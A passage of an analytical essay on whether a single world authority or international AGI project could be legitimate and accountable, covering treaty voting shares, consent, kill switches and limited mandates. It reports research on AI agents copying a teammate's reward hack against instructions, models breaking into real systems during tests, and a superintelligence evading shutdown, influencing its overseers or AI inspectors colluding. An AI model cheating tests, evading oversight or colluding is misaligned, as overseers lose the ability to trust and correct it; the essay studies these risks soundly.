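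Nobody told the respondents that the government might have no rivals, that their descendants might be unable to abolish it, or that an AI project might create it. Adding a sentence or two of reassuring detail raised support by about twenty points, so alarming details might well lower it. Expressing support in a survey also does not authorise anyone to create such a government.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, raises the same difficulty. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not define buy-in or specify which public has to give it. If only Americans approved of an American project, everyone else would still have to live with the consequences. People might also welcome superintelligence for its medicines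 without agreeing that whoever controlled it could rule them. So strong public buy-in might justify building the technology, but a right to rule would need a separate decision.

### A coalition of nine

The most detailed proposal for who should control AGI is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which MacAskill drafts a treaty in plain English. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would start with nine democracies. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The others, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

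Members would agree to train frontier models only through the project or with its permission. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

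Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and promises that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan limits other countries' influence to a few decisions so that it would be more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic.

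With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone and block any decision. It would need other members' votes to reach two-thirds, and how many depends on which shares carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, those votes would disappear and every country's share of the remaining votes would rise. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Votes are supposed to follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members.

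| Who buys the 23% | Do the reserved 10% carry votes? | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 ÷ 100 = 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 52 ÷ 90 = 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself once the shares that carry votes fell to 78% of the total, since its 52% is two-thirds of 78%. Companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points for this to happen if the reserved shares carry votes, but only 12 if they do not. The United States might also start out with two-thirds, unless the treaty let someone vote the unsold shares.

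The rule about founders would then be the only real limit. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need five partners for a major decision, and any four of the others could block it. But this rule appears only in MacAskill's summary and explanation of the plan. The draft treaty requires just two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty by itself. This may be an oversight in a draft that MacAskill expects to be wrong in many details, but leaving it in would be a serious mistake. The proposal also has physical safeguards, including kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders.

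MacAskill and Hadshar prefer several governments to one because it is harder for several leaders to plot together. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of their note on the subject, uses the example of a democratic leader who has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four such leaders had to cooperate, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the number of leaders needed depends on the voting rule. The chance is 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01%, for a major decision that requires six founders, but still 20% for an ordinary decision, which only the American president has to want. The calculation also assumes that each leader turns autocratic independently, but authoritarian movements often spread among allies.

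### Whether the coalition has the world's consent

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. Forethought concedes that so small a group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but would receive about 1% of the equity from the reserved shares. The United States would hold over two hundred times as much equity per person as India.

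Even the founders' consent is doubtful. Of the five founding countries that Ghassim and Pauli surveyed, majorities in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea supported a democratic world government focused on global issues, but only 45% of Americans did. The United States, which would have the most votes, was the only country in the survey whose public opposed the idea. Americans might accept the project more easily because it would not call itself a world government. But if it became one, their acceptance of the project would not amount to consent to a world government.

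Other countries would join partly out of fear. Forethought says that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries that stayed out could face "total disempowerment". A country that signs to avoid this chooses sensibly, but it does not freely accept the coalition's authority. Consent given in return for the promised benefits has the same weakness. If AI produces most of what the world trades, a country that would lose all AI-related trade by refusing is in much the same position as Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

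MacAskill and Hadshar also have a principled reason for not including everyone, which is that going from hundreds of millions of people to eight billion adds only one order of magnitude. But by this measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten is worth as much as giving a say to the nine-tenths of humanity whom the coalition leaves out.

The scale also undermines MacAskill and Hadshar's preference for a coalition. Moving from the United States, with about 350 million people, to the nine founders, with 760 million, adds only a third of an order of magnitude. Moving from the nine founders to the whole world adds slightly more than one, about three times as much. By this measure, if adding eight allies to an American project is worth the trouble, adding everyone else is worth much more. MacAskill and Hadshar could answer that they want allies mainly to prevent autocracy, but then their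 argument depends little on the number of people represented.

They value larger numbers because a group with more varied moral views is more likely to include some thoughtful ones. But variety depends on both who is included and how many. The nine founders are all rich democracies allied with the United States, so adding India or Nigeria might bring in more new moral views than adding another ally of the same size.

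Their other reason is that most beings who matter morally would have no representation either way, because they are future people, animals or digital minds. This is true, but it is a poor reason to leave out people who could be asked. Concern for future people may even favour wider membership. About 95% of children today are born outside the nine countries, and if parents are better than strangers at guessing what their children will want, including those parents would represent future people better.

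The survey figures do not settle the matter either. Forethought fears that global democracy might lead to authoritarianism, because support for a strong leader or military rule was 64% across 24 countries but 31% in those most likely to join. The figures appear to come from the survey in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought probably got 64% by weighting countries by population. If so, India accounts for about 35 of the 64 percentage points, because it has around two-fifths of the people in those countries.

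Weighting by population is reasonable if the worry is about a world parliament with one vote per person. But the question was about how people's own country should be governed, and someone who would trust a strong leader at home might not want a foreign one ruling the world. Pew Research Center also asked people how to improve their democracy, and no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it. In India and Indonesia, where most people told Pew that they could accept a strong leader or military rule, about 80% of Ghassim and Pauli's respondents supported a democratic world government. These people may want both elections and a strong leader, or they may tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Either way, the 64% is weak evidence that they would vote for a world dictator. Almost a third of people in the countries most likely to join also found authoritarian rule acceptable.

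### Can legitimacy come later?

A defender of the coalition could admit all this and reply that no government began with everyone's consent. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005) makes this reply best in *The Problem of Global Justice*. He thinks that people owe one another full social justice only when they live under the same sovereign, so global justice would require a global sovereign. He does not expect it to begin well, because within countries, he says, illegitimate power came first. Ella (2023), in *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, quotes his explanation that unjust regimes "create the centralized power that can then be contested". On this view, an unfair world authority could be the first step towards a fair one.

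Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reject Nagel's claim that global justice requires a global state. If they are right, people can demand fairer rules on trade or AI from existing institutions, without creating an unjust sovereign first.

Nagel's history is broadly right, but his explanation depends on power being "contested". South Africa's white minority government gave up power under pressure, not because its rule had matured. Black workers went on strike, townships became ungovernable, and other countries imposed sanctions. The government still had the stronger army, but it could not run the economy without the people it oppressed. It negotiated, and in 1994 every adult could vote. Kings generally granted powers to parliaments because they needed taxes or soldiers.

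A singleton with a machine workforce might need nothing from its subjects. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that constraints on government depend on a balance of power, and that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, even if a democracy built the superintelligence. People might avoid this default by dividing control from the start. If they didn't, the ruler would have no reason to listen to the subjects' complaints, and Nagel's process would stop after its first step.

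Time alone would not supply the missing consent. Hume observed that people eventually come to regard a family of conquerors as their lawful rulers. But he also imagined a usurper whose troops keep such good order for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even murmurs. He wrote that nobody could claim the people had consented to this usurper if they secretly hated him. Their joy when the old prince returns shows how unwillingly they had obeyed. Under a single world authority, no former ruler could return, so nobody might ever learn whether a century of calm reflected acceptance or despair.

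A ruler might still give up power without being forced to. The king of Bhutan introduced parliamentary elections in 2008, although many of his subjects would have preferred him to go on ruling. A single world authority could do the same, and people might then freely vote to accept what it had become. Their vote would count as consent only if they could choose to dissolve the authority and whoever controlled its machines could not ignore the result. Under those conditions people could resist the authority, so a ruler with irresistible power can start the change to legitimate rule but cannot complete it without giving up that power.

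## Accountability without an outside power

People who freely accepted a single world authority would still need a way to hold it to its terms. They would have to be able to see what it does, make it justify its actions, and penalize it if the justification is not good enough. A government that can never lose office has little reason to care what people learn about it, even if it publishes everything. Penalties also depend on people being able to see what the government does, since they would otherwise punish it more or less at random.

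It also matters who holds an institution to account. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. That kind of accountability may only preserve an institution's faults. A singleton could likewise be accountable to a few founding governments while the rest of humanity had no power over it.

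### Control that people share

Pettit holds that a state is legitimate only to the extent that its citizens share equally in controlling it. If you are spending too much on weekend trips abroad, you might give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When you ask for it on a Friday and he refuses, he interferes with you but does not dominate you, because he is acting on your terms. Citizens cannot each set separate terms for a state, so Pettit asks instead that everyone have equal access to a system of influence, and that this system push the state towards terms everyone can accept.

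He offers a test of whether the influence is strong enough. If a zoning decision lowers the value of your house, you should be able to regard it as tough luck, like damage from a storm. You could not see it that way if the officials had imposed their own will on you.

An authority can govern well and still fail this test. Pettit imagines a committee that always governs by considerations everybody recognises as relevant. Like the benevolent despot, the committee still dominates its subjects unless other people can make it hard for it to govern in any other way. His list of suitable institutions includes competitive elections, limits on the influence of wealth, independent auditors, and challenges in the courts, the media and the streets.

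All of these institutions can work without a foreign country. Pettit doubts that the freedom to leave a state would be much protection by itself, since people who could move freely between dominating states would only be choosing which one dominates them. So his theory does not rule out a legitimate singleton, as long as its people can force it to respect their terms.

### A lower standard for global institutions

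Buchanan and Keohane think it is unrealistic to demand full democracy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In its place they propose several conditions:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
- No feasible alternative would provide much greater benefits.
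- Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and to argue about which standards it should meet.

An institution does not have to satisfy every condition perfectly, but the more it satisfies, the stronger its claim.

The last condition addresses the problem that insiders always know more than outsiders. Campaign groups, journalists and experts each hold a few pieces of information about an institution, and its officials cannot predict when someone will put the damaging pieces together. This uncertainty gives the officials a reason to behave well. If they refuse to open their files, outsiders can conclude that they are hiding something.

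A singleton could meet some of Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which does not require world elections. Journalists and campaigners could monitor it from inside its territory, as long as it left them alone. But the standard relies mainly on national legislatures to impose penalties, and it is meant for institutions that have no monopoly of force and need the consent of states for their major actions. States can leave the World Trade Organization if they accept serious losses, but they could not leave a singleton without its permission. The lower standard is reasonable for weak institutions because states can still resist them, so a supreme authority should have to meet a standard closer to Pettit's.

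### What backs a penalty

The most favourable case is a world republic run by humans, with elections, independent courts and divided powers. Even there, a president might lose an election and defy a court order to leave. If he ruled an ordinary country, other governments could refuse to recognise him, freeze his money or shelter his opponents, but under a world republic there would be no other governments to do so.

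Still, constitutional penalties do not usually depend on foreigners. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Enough legislators got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, many of the soldiers held back, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. The court had no army, but its ruling worked because the people Yoon would have needed to defy it were unwilling to help him. South Korea also had allies and trading partners whose reaction he had to consider, so the case does not isolate the effect of internal checks, but it suggests that they can provide most of the constraint on a leader.

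A world republic that replaced its soldiers and officials with machines would lose this protection unless it built a way to refuse orders into the chain of command. Regions could control their own police, or military machines could reject any order that lacked a code held by the legislature. But a region with enough force to resist an unlawful president could also fight a lawful one, which is how Waltz's civil war might start. Machines that obey only the lawful president would also need a way to identify that person, and in a disputed election both candidates will claim the office.

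These are familiar problems of constitutional design, and some federations have managed them for a long time, so a human-run singleton could be accountable to some degree. Its margin for error would be smaller than a country's, because nobody outside could help restore its checks if they all failed.

### When the overseers cannot judge

South Korea's legislators understood what Yoon was doing. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines what happens to oversight when the ruler is far more capable than the people watching it.

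Rost examines a superintelligent system with much less power than a singleton. It has a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human governments keep all their other powers, may suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. An AI with supreme power would presumably do worse on his six tests, all of which he thinks a proposal must pass.

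| Test | Question | What it would take to fix the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it answer and penalise it? | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | New political theory |
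| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Could everything else keep working if it failed? | Better institutions |

Better institutions might include independent reviewers who enforce the limits of the system's mandate, and several AI systems instead of one, so that a single failure would not cause the whole arrangement to fail. Rost does not think institutions can repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. The theories behind those two tests assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds, and he thinks philosophers would need new theories for cases where they do not.

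He explains the main problem by comparing the system with a central bank. Elected politicians let central banks set interest rates independently, but the banks publish their minutes, their governors testify to legislatures, and politicians choose the next governor. These checks can make up for one another, since a governor may still have to testify if the bank explains its decisions badly, and may still lose the job after satisfying the legislature.

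These checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and whether the governor's excuses make sense. If they couldn't, they would learn little from the published minutes, be unable to evaluate the testimony, and not know when to replace anyone. Checks that are independent when humans oversee other humans would then fail together, because they all rely on the overseers' judgement.

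Adding human checks on an AI does little good if many of its abuses are of a kind that no human can recognise. As an invented example, suppose that a legislature, a court and the press each have an 80% chance of catching an abuse of power. If they work independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of abuses. But if no human can recognise half of the AI's abuses, all three will miss that half and 0.8% of the rest, or 50.4% in total. A fourth human check with the same 80% chance would cut the first figure to 0.16%, but the second only to 50.1%.

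This is the most valuable idea in the paper, but it fits badly with Rost's classification. He lists accountability among the failures that technical progress could fix, but better tools for reading an AI's workings would only help people see them. People would still have to judge what they saw. Rost concedes that his classification may understate the problem.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

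An authority's reasoning may be hidden, or it may be beyond human understanding. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of hidden reasoning. Its developer kept the method secret as a commercial asset, but the program is a simple statistical model that an expert could understand after seeing the method. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it as long as they received written warnings about its limits.

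Even if a superintelligence published every step of its reasoning, people might be unable to follow it. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the judge thinks in much the same way, but Rost expects superintelligent reasoning to be different in kind. If an AI governs better than people because it can think in ways they cannot, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove its advantage.

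Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, offers a partial remedy for cases where nobody can explain each decision. The operators of an AI system could publish stable principles about what it will and will not do, send people short letters explaining the most serious decisions, and guarantee a review to anyone who objects. However, Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, so these measures might persuade people to accept an AI's rule without giving it any right to rule. A review helps only if the reviewer can tell a good decision from a bad one.

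Rost is less convincing when he concludes that people who cannot follow an authority's reasoning also cannot judge its performance. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Hardly anyone could find the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a particular 200-digit number, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer. Similarly, people do not need to understand a government's reasoning to know that it has put them in prison or that their village has no water. They can tell in the same way whether a government respects most of the basic rights on Buchanan and Keohane's list.

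An AI's claim to have prevented a catastrophe would be much harder to check, which is already a problem for the argument from necessity. Rost adds that a system that understands its overseers well could influence the measures they use to judge it. People might therefore be able to hold a superintelligence to a minimum of decent treatment, provided they could still talk freely to one another, but they would have much more trouble telling whether the sacrifices it demanded were necessary.

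Rost also considers the objection that his result is circular. His tests come from democratic and republican theory, which demands that citizens understand and control their rulers, so a ruler defined as beyond their understanding was bound to fail. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests. Central banks largely pass on accountability, and sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that not everything fails the tests, but the critic's complaint was that this particular case fails by definition. Rost's better reply is to state which commitments each failure depends on. A follower of Raz, who thinks authority depends on how well it serves people, could then reject the demand for understandable reasons and argue only about the AI's record.

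His argument is also weak because it assumes that humans face a single superintelligence alone. He admits that several systems checking one another might change the result.

### Switches and divided weights

The simplest remedy is to give people a penalty they can impose even if they cannot follow the AI's reasoning. In MacAskill's plan for an AGI project with nine founding countries, published by Forethought, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible".

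A shutdown switch would not solve the problem of judgement, because knowing when to use it takes expertise. The threat of shutdown would also become less believable over time, because once hospitals, farms and power grids depended on the AI, shutting it down would badly hurt the people who did it.

MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could shut the project down alone. Suppose each of the nine independently has a 2% chance per year, an invented figure, of trying to shut it down by mistake or out of spite. If any one of them can do it, there is about a 17% chance per year that somebody will. If two have to act, the chance falls to about 1%, but a leader who has found a real danger must then persuade a colleague in time.

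Dividing the weights protects stored copies, but chips need the weights in usable form to run the model. A government that seized a working data centre might be able to extract them unless the hardware prevented it.

MacAskill intends both measures to stop the United States from taking over the project, not to stop the AI. They suit that purpose fairly well, because the other founders would have data centres on their own soil, guarded by their own soldiers. In effect, the founders would be outside powers to one another. This protection would disappear if the project grew strong enough to disarm its founders. The measures would do less against a superintelligence, which could behave well until it had copies elsewhere, or could persuade some of the leaders not to act.

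If the switches did work, the people who held them, not the machine, would have supreme power. That partly answers Sparrow's complaint that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, but only those nine governments could do it. Everyone else would need some way to hold the nine to account.

### AI systems that check one another

Overseers might be able to rely on the judgement of other AI systems instead of their own. Adelstein, for example, suggests that models from several companies should have to agree before a plan goes ahead. This would restore some of the independence that Rost thinks human checks would lose, as long as the AI systems did not also fail together.

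Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how bad behaviour spreads among AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy that test and told them to report any task they could not complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result.

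One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the team's records went on to cheat, though nearly all of them could see that the reviewer had rejected it. In a government made up of many AI agents, one agent's offence could similarly teach the others a method even after an inspector had rejected it.

Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early ones. A warning in the team's chat left 20% of agents cheating when the records did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% when they showed that it had. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did.

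The choice of model mattered too. Most of the experiments, including the one that tested a reviewer, used copies of a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result supports using different models to check one another, but it does not show that one company's models are reliable. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

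All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments the experimenters planted the first cheat. The cheats were also easy for another AI to recognise, but a superintelligence's abuses might not be. So the study shows that AI checks can influence one another in unwanted ways, but not how often a system of AI inspectors would fail.

AI systems might also cooperate against the public without anyone planning it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Two AI inspectors could similarly learn that each does better by overlooking the other's faults. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of radiologists who rely on AI until they can no longer catch its mistakes. Human overseers who let one AI inspect another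 might lose their skills in the same way.

Even a perfect system of AI inspectors would not satisfy Pettit unless the public controlled it.

### How well outsiders can judge today

Outsiders already find it difficult to judge a company that builds AI, which should be far easier than judging a superintelligent ruler. In 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

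The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based on limited abilities will weaken as the models improve, even as people need it more.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers know what kind of evidence they are missing, but they have to trust METR's description of it. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence,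 so seeing everything would not have settled the matter.

The reviewers' access revealed a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Having to show records to outsiders can also make insiders check them more carefully. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While gathering material to share with METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed, which led them to a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million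 that looked suspicious, far more than any human team could read. Overseers therefore already depend partly on the system they oversee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

METR can see a good deal and can sometimes make Anthropic respond to its criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. But METR cannot fine the company or shut down a model. Its criticism matters because customers can choose another company, employees can leave for a competitor, and governments can pass laws. A developer whose AI ruled the world would face none of these pressures. It would have much less reason to let reviewers in, although it could no longer use rivals as an excuse for removing evidence.

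## Limited mandates: whether a supreme power can be held to a narrow task

If people cannot judge everything a supreme authority does, they could try to limit its tasks. A limited mandate grants authority only for listed tasks, often for a fixed time. It suits the argument from necessity especially well, because someone who thinks only a world authority can prevent a catastrophe could ask for one that does nothing else.

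### The minimal enforcer and the AI Nanny

Bostrom imagines the most modest ruler of this kind, a barely noticeable machine that would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that it would meddle in details or try to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often do. Presumably it would stop wars and leave schools, taxes and marriages to others, but he does not list what it must not do.

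By Bostrom's definition, any singleton must also be able to control taxation and territory. The minimal enforcer is therefore a very powerful ruler that uses little of its power. Pettit would still count that unused power as domination. Being hard to notice is also a drawback, because if a promising line of research kept failing, scientists would not know whether the idea was bad or the enforcer had sabotaged it.

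Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, gave a fuller specification. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would keep the world safe while people worked out how to build something better. He called it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It would be only "somewhat" more intelligent than people, though he suggests that the gap might resemble the one between humans and apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include these:

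- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food and housing.
- Stop people from developing any technology that could get in the way of its other goals.
- Avoid changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
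- Stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.

This mandate is broad, since abolishing scarcity could mean running most of the economy. At the planned end of its rule, the Nanny would hand the world to another AI rather than return power to people, so the singleton would continue. Goertzel says that if nobody knew how to build a good successor after 200 years, one option would be to launch the Nanny again. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that holds back vastly superhuman AI forever.

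The Nanny's goals could conflict too. If 80% of people feared the successor in the two-hundredth year and wanted the Nanny to stay, it would have to decide whether its orders to leave matter more than its strong inhibition against doing what most people oppose. A shutdown switch could also interfere with its goals, so on a literal reading the Nanny should stop people from building one.

Goertzel is frank about the risks. He answers "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. He finds the idea odious, as he does government, but thinks it may be necessary, and he challenges critics to name a realistic alternative that is less odious. The challenge is fair, though a treaty with inspections might meet it.

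### Who could enforce the limit

A singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, so nobody outside it can force it to keep to its task. Suppose the world creates an agency to prevent nuclear war and gives an assembly the right to dissolve it. If the agency could ignore the assembly, that right cannot be enforced. If the assembly could enforce its decision by itself, then supreme power belongs to the assembly, or to the two bodies together, and the agency is only a department. If the assembly would need help from the armies of independent states, there is no singleton.

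Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign must also put a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge becomes a new sovereign, who needs another judge, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that a sovereign cannot be subject to the laws he makes. But he assumed too quickly that one person or body must hold supreme power. In many federations, courts, legislatures and armies depend on one another, and none of them can rule alone.

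A singleton could be divided into parts that hold each other to their tasks. It would then enforce its own legal limits, which would fail if the parts combined or one overpowered the rest. The alternative is to build the limits into the singleton's motives or design.

Anyone who proposes a limited singleton has to explain why a body that independent states can dissolve could not do the same job. States could not dissolve a supreme power, so people would lose the most reliable way of keeping it to its task.

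### Mandates that end

The Roman Republic limited its strongest office by time and purpose. In an emergency, a consul, normally at the Senate's request, named a dictator with full authority to deal with it. The dictator could serve for at most six months, and his task was to preserve the constitution, not to change it. In a partly legendary story, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* attributes the office's success to three conditions: the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, his society expected him to step down, and he would have suffered politically if he had refused.

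These conditions weakened once generals led armies that depended on them for land and money. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and became dictator with no time limit and the authority to rewrite the constitution, which removed both of the old limits. He later resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar went from short terms to a ten-year term and then, early in 44 BC, to a dictatorship for life. Senators murdered him within weeks, but this did not save the Republic.

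The six-month limit on Roman dictators probably held for so long because a dictator who stayed on could not count on his soldiers to fight for him. A ruler with a machine army would be in Sulla's position from the start, and would leave only if he chose to.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AGI project, is a more encouraging precedent. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that gave the US 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US promised to renegotiate later in return for quick and favourable terms. The renegotiated agreements capped the American share at 40%, took management of the system away from an American company, and made it easier for members to set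 up regional systems.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and set members the goal of having them in force by 1970. The permanent arrangements took effect only in February 1973, after three rounds of conferences. The interim terms continued until then, so the member that liked them best could have gained by stalling.

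The US probably settled because it still needed the others. It wanted to win over foreign governments in the Cold War, and a global system was of little use unless other countries built ground stations or let Americans build them. Any member could also leave on three months' notice.

Forethought has copied the interim arrangement in MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project. Permanent arrangements would be due within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came sooner. In their note on world government, Hadshar and MacAskill give a good reason not to settle everything now. They argue that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

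But five years could be far too long. If an intelligence explosion produces a century of technological progress in less than ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the project could make more than fifty years' worth of progress before the permanent arrangements were due. By then it might need nothing from the countries it had promised to bargain with. The people whose power was being renegotiated would also control the AGI that helped to design the new government.

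The treaty's drafters would also have to choose what happens if the date passes without an agreement. If the interim terms continue, whoever benefits from them can delay. If the project's authority lapses, members who rely on it for protection may accept bad terms to save it. A better rule might reduce the strongest member's power the longer the delay lasts. Suppose the United States began with 52% of the votes and lost four percentage points for each year of delay. It would lose its majority after one year and have 32% after five. That would give it a reason to settle, provided the votes still controlled the machines.

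A promise to review a mandate is weaker than a fixed end date. In 1945 many small and medium-sized states objected to giving five countries a permanent veto in the UN Security Council. The Global Governance Forum's *The 2024 UN "Summit of the Future"* quotes the German diplomat Georg Witschel, who thinks the prospect of a review conference did much to overcome their resistance. Article 109 of the UN Charter automatically placed a proposal to call such a conference on the General Assembly's agenda if none had met within about ten years.

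On 21 November 1955 the UN General Assembly voted by 43 to 6, with 9 abstentions, to hold a conference to review the Charter, according to the United Nations' record of its resolutions. But the resolution set no date beyond "at an appropriate time". *Reviving Article 109* (Sharei, 2026) describes how the Assembly set up a committee to choose a date and place, renewed its mandate six times, and in 1967 simply decided to keep it in existence. The conference has never met. Ponzio (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, was still looking for a way to bring it about.

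Sharei thinks reform is more feasible than it looks. The permanent members cannot veto the calling of a conference, though all five must ratify any change to the Charter. In 1963 only one of them voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 members, yet all five ratified the change within twenty months. But that reform did not affect their vetoes. Smaller states had the most influence over the veto before they signed the Charter, and even then they accepted a promise instead of a change to the veto.

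### Who decides whether a ruler has gone too far

A list of powers restrains a ruler only if someone else can decide what the list covers. The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council the task of maintaining international peace and security, and Article 2(7) forbids the UN to intervene in essentially domestic matters. However, this protection does not apply to enforcement measures, which the Council can order once it has found a threat to the peace. Under Article 39, the Council makes that finding itself. It can then call for anything from cutting off a country's trade and communications to military action.

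If a government let small companies train powerful AI in secret, this might look like a domestic matter, but it would stop being one if nine members of the Council, including the five permanent ones, called it a threat to the peace. An opinion article in The National (2026) warns that when the definition of a threat depends on what those five will accept, decisions under Article 39 depend more on a vote than on law.

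The Council has not used this freedom to rule the world, mainly because it is weak. Its members often disagree, and it never gained the armed force its founders imagined. The committee meant to direct that force was effectively defunct by 1948, as van der Merwe and Hadshar note in *Research note on the UN Charter*. States with their own armies and vetoes have therefore restrained the Council more than the wording of its mandate has. If a singleton existed, those armies would be gone or under its control.

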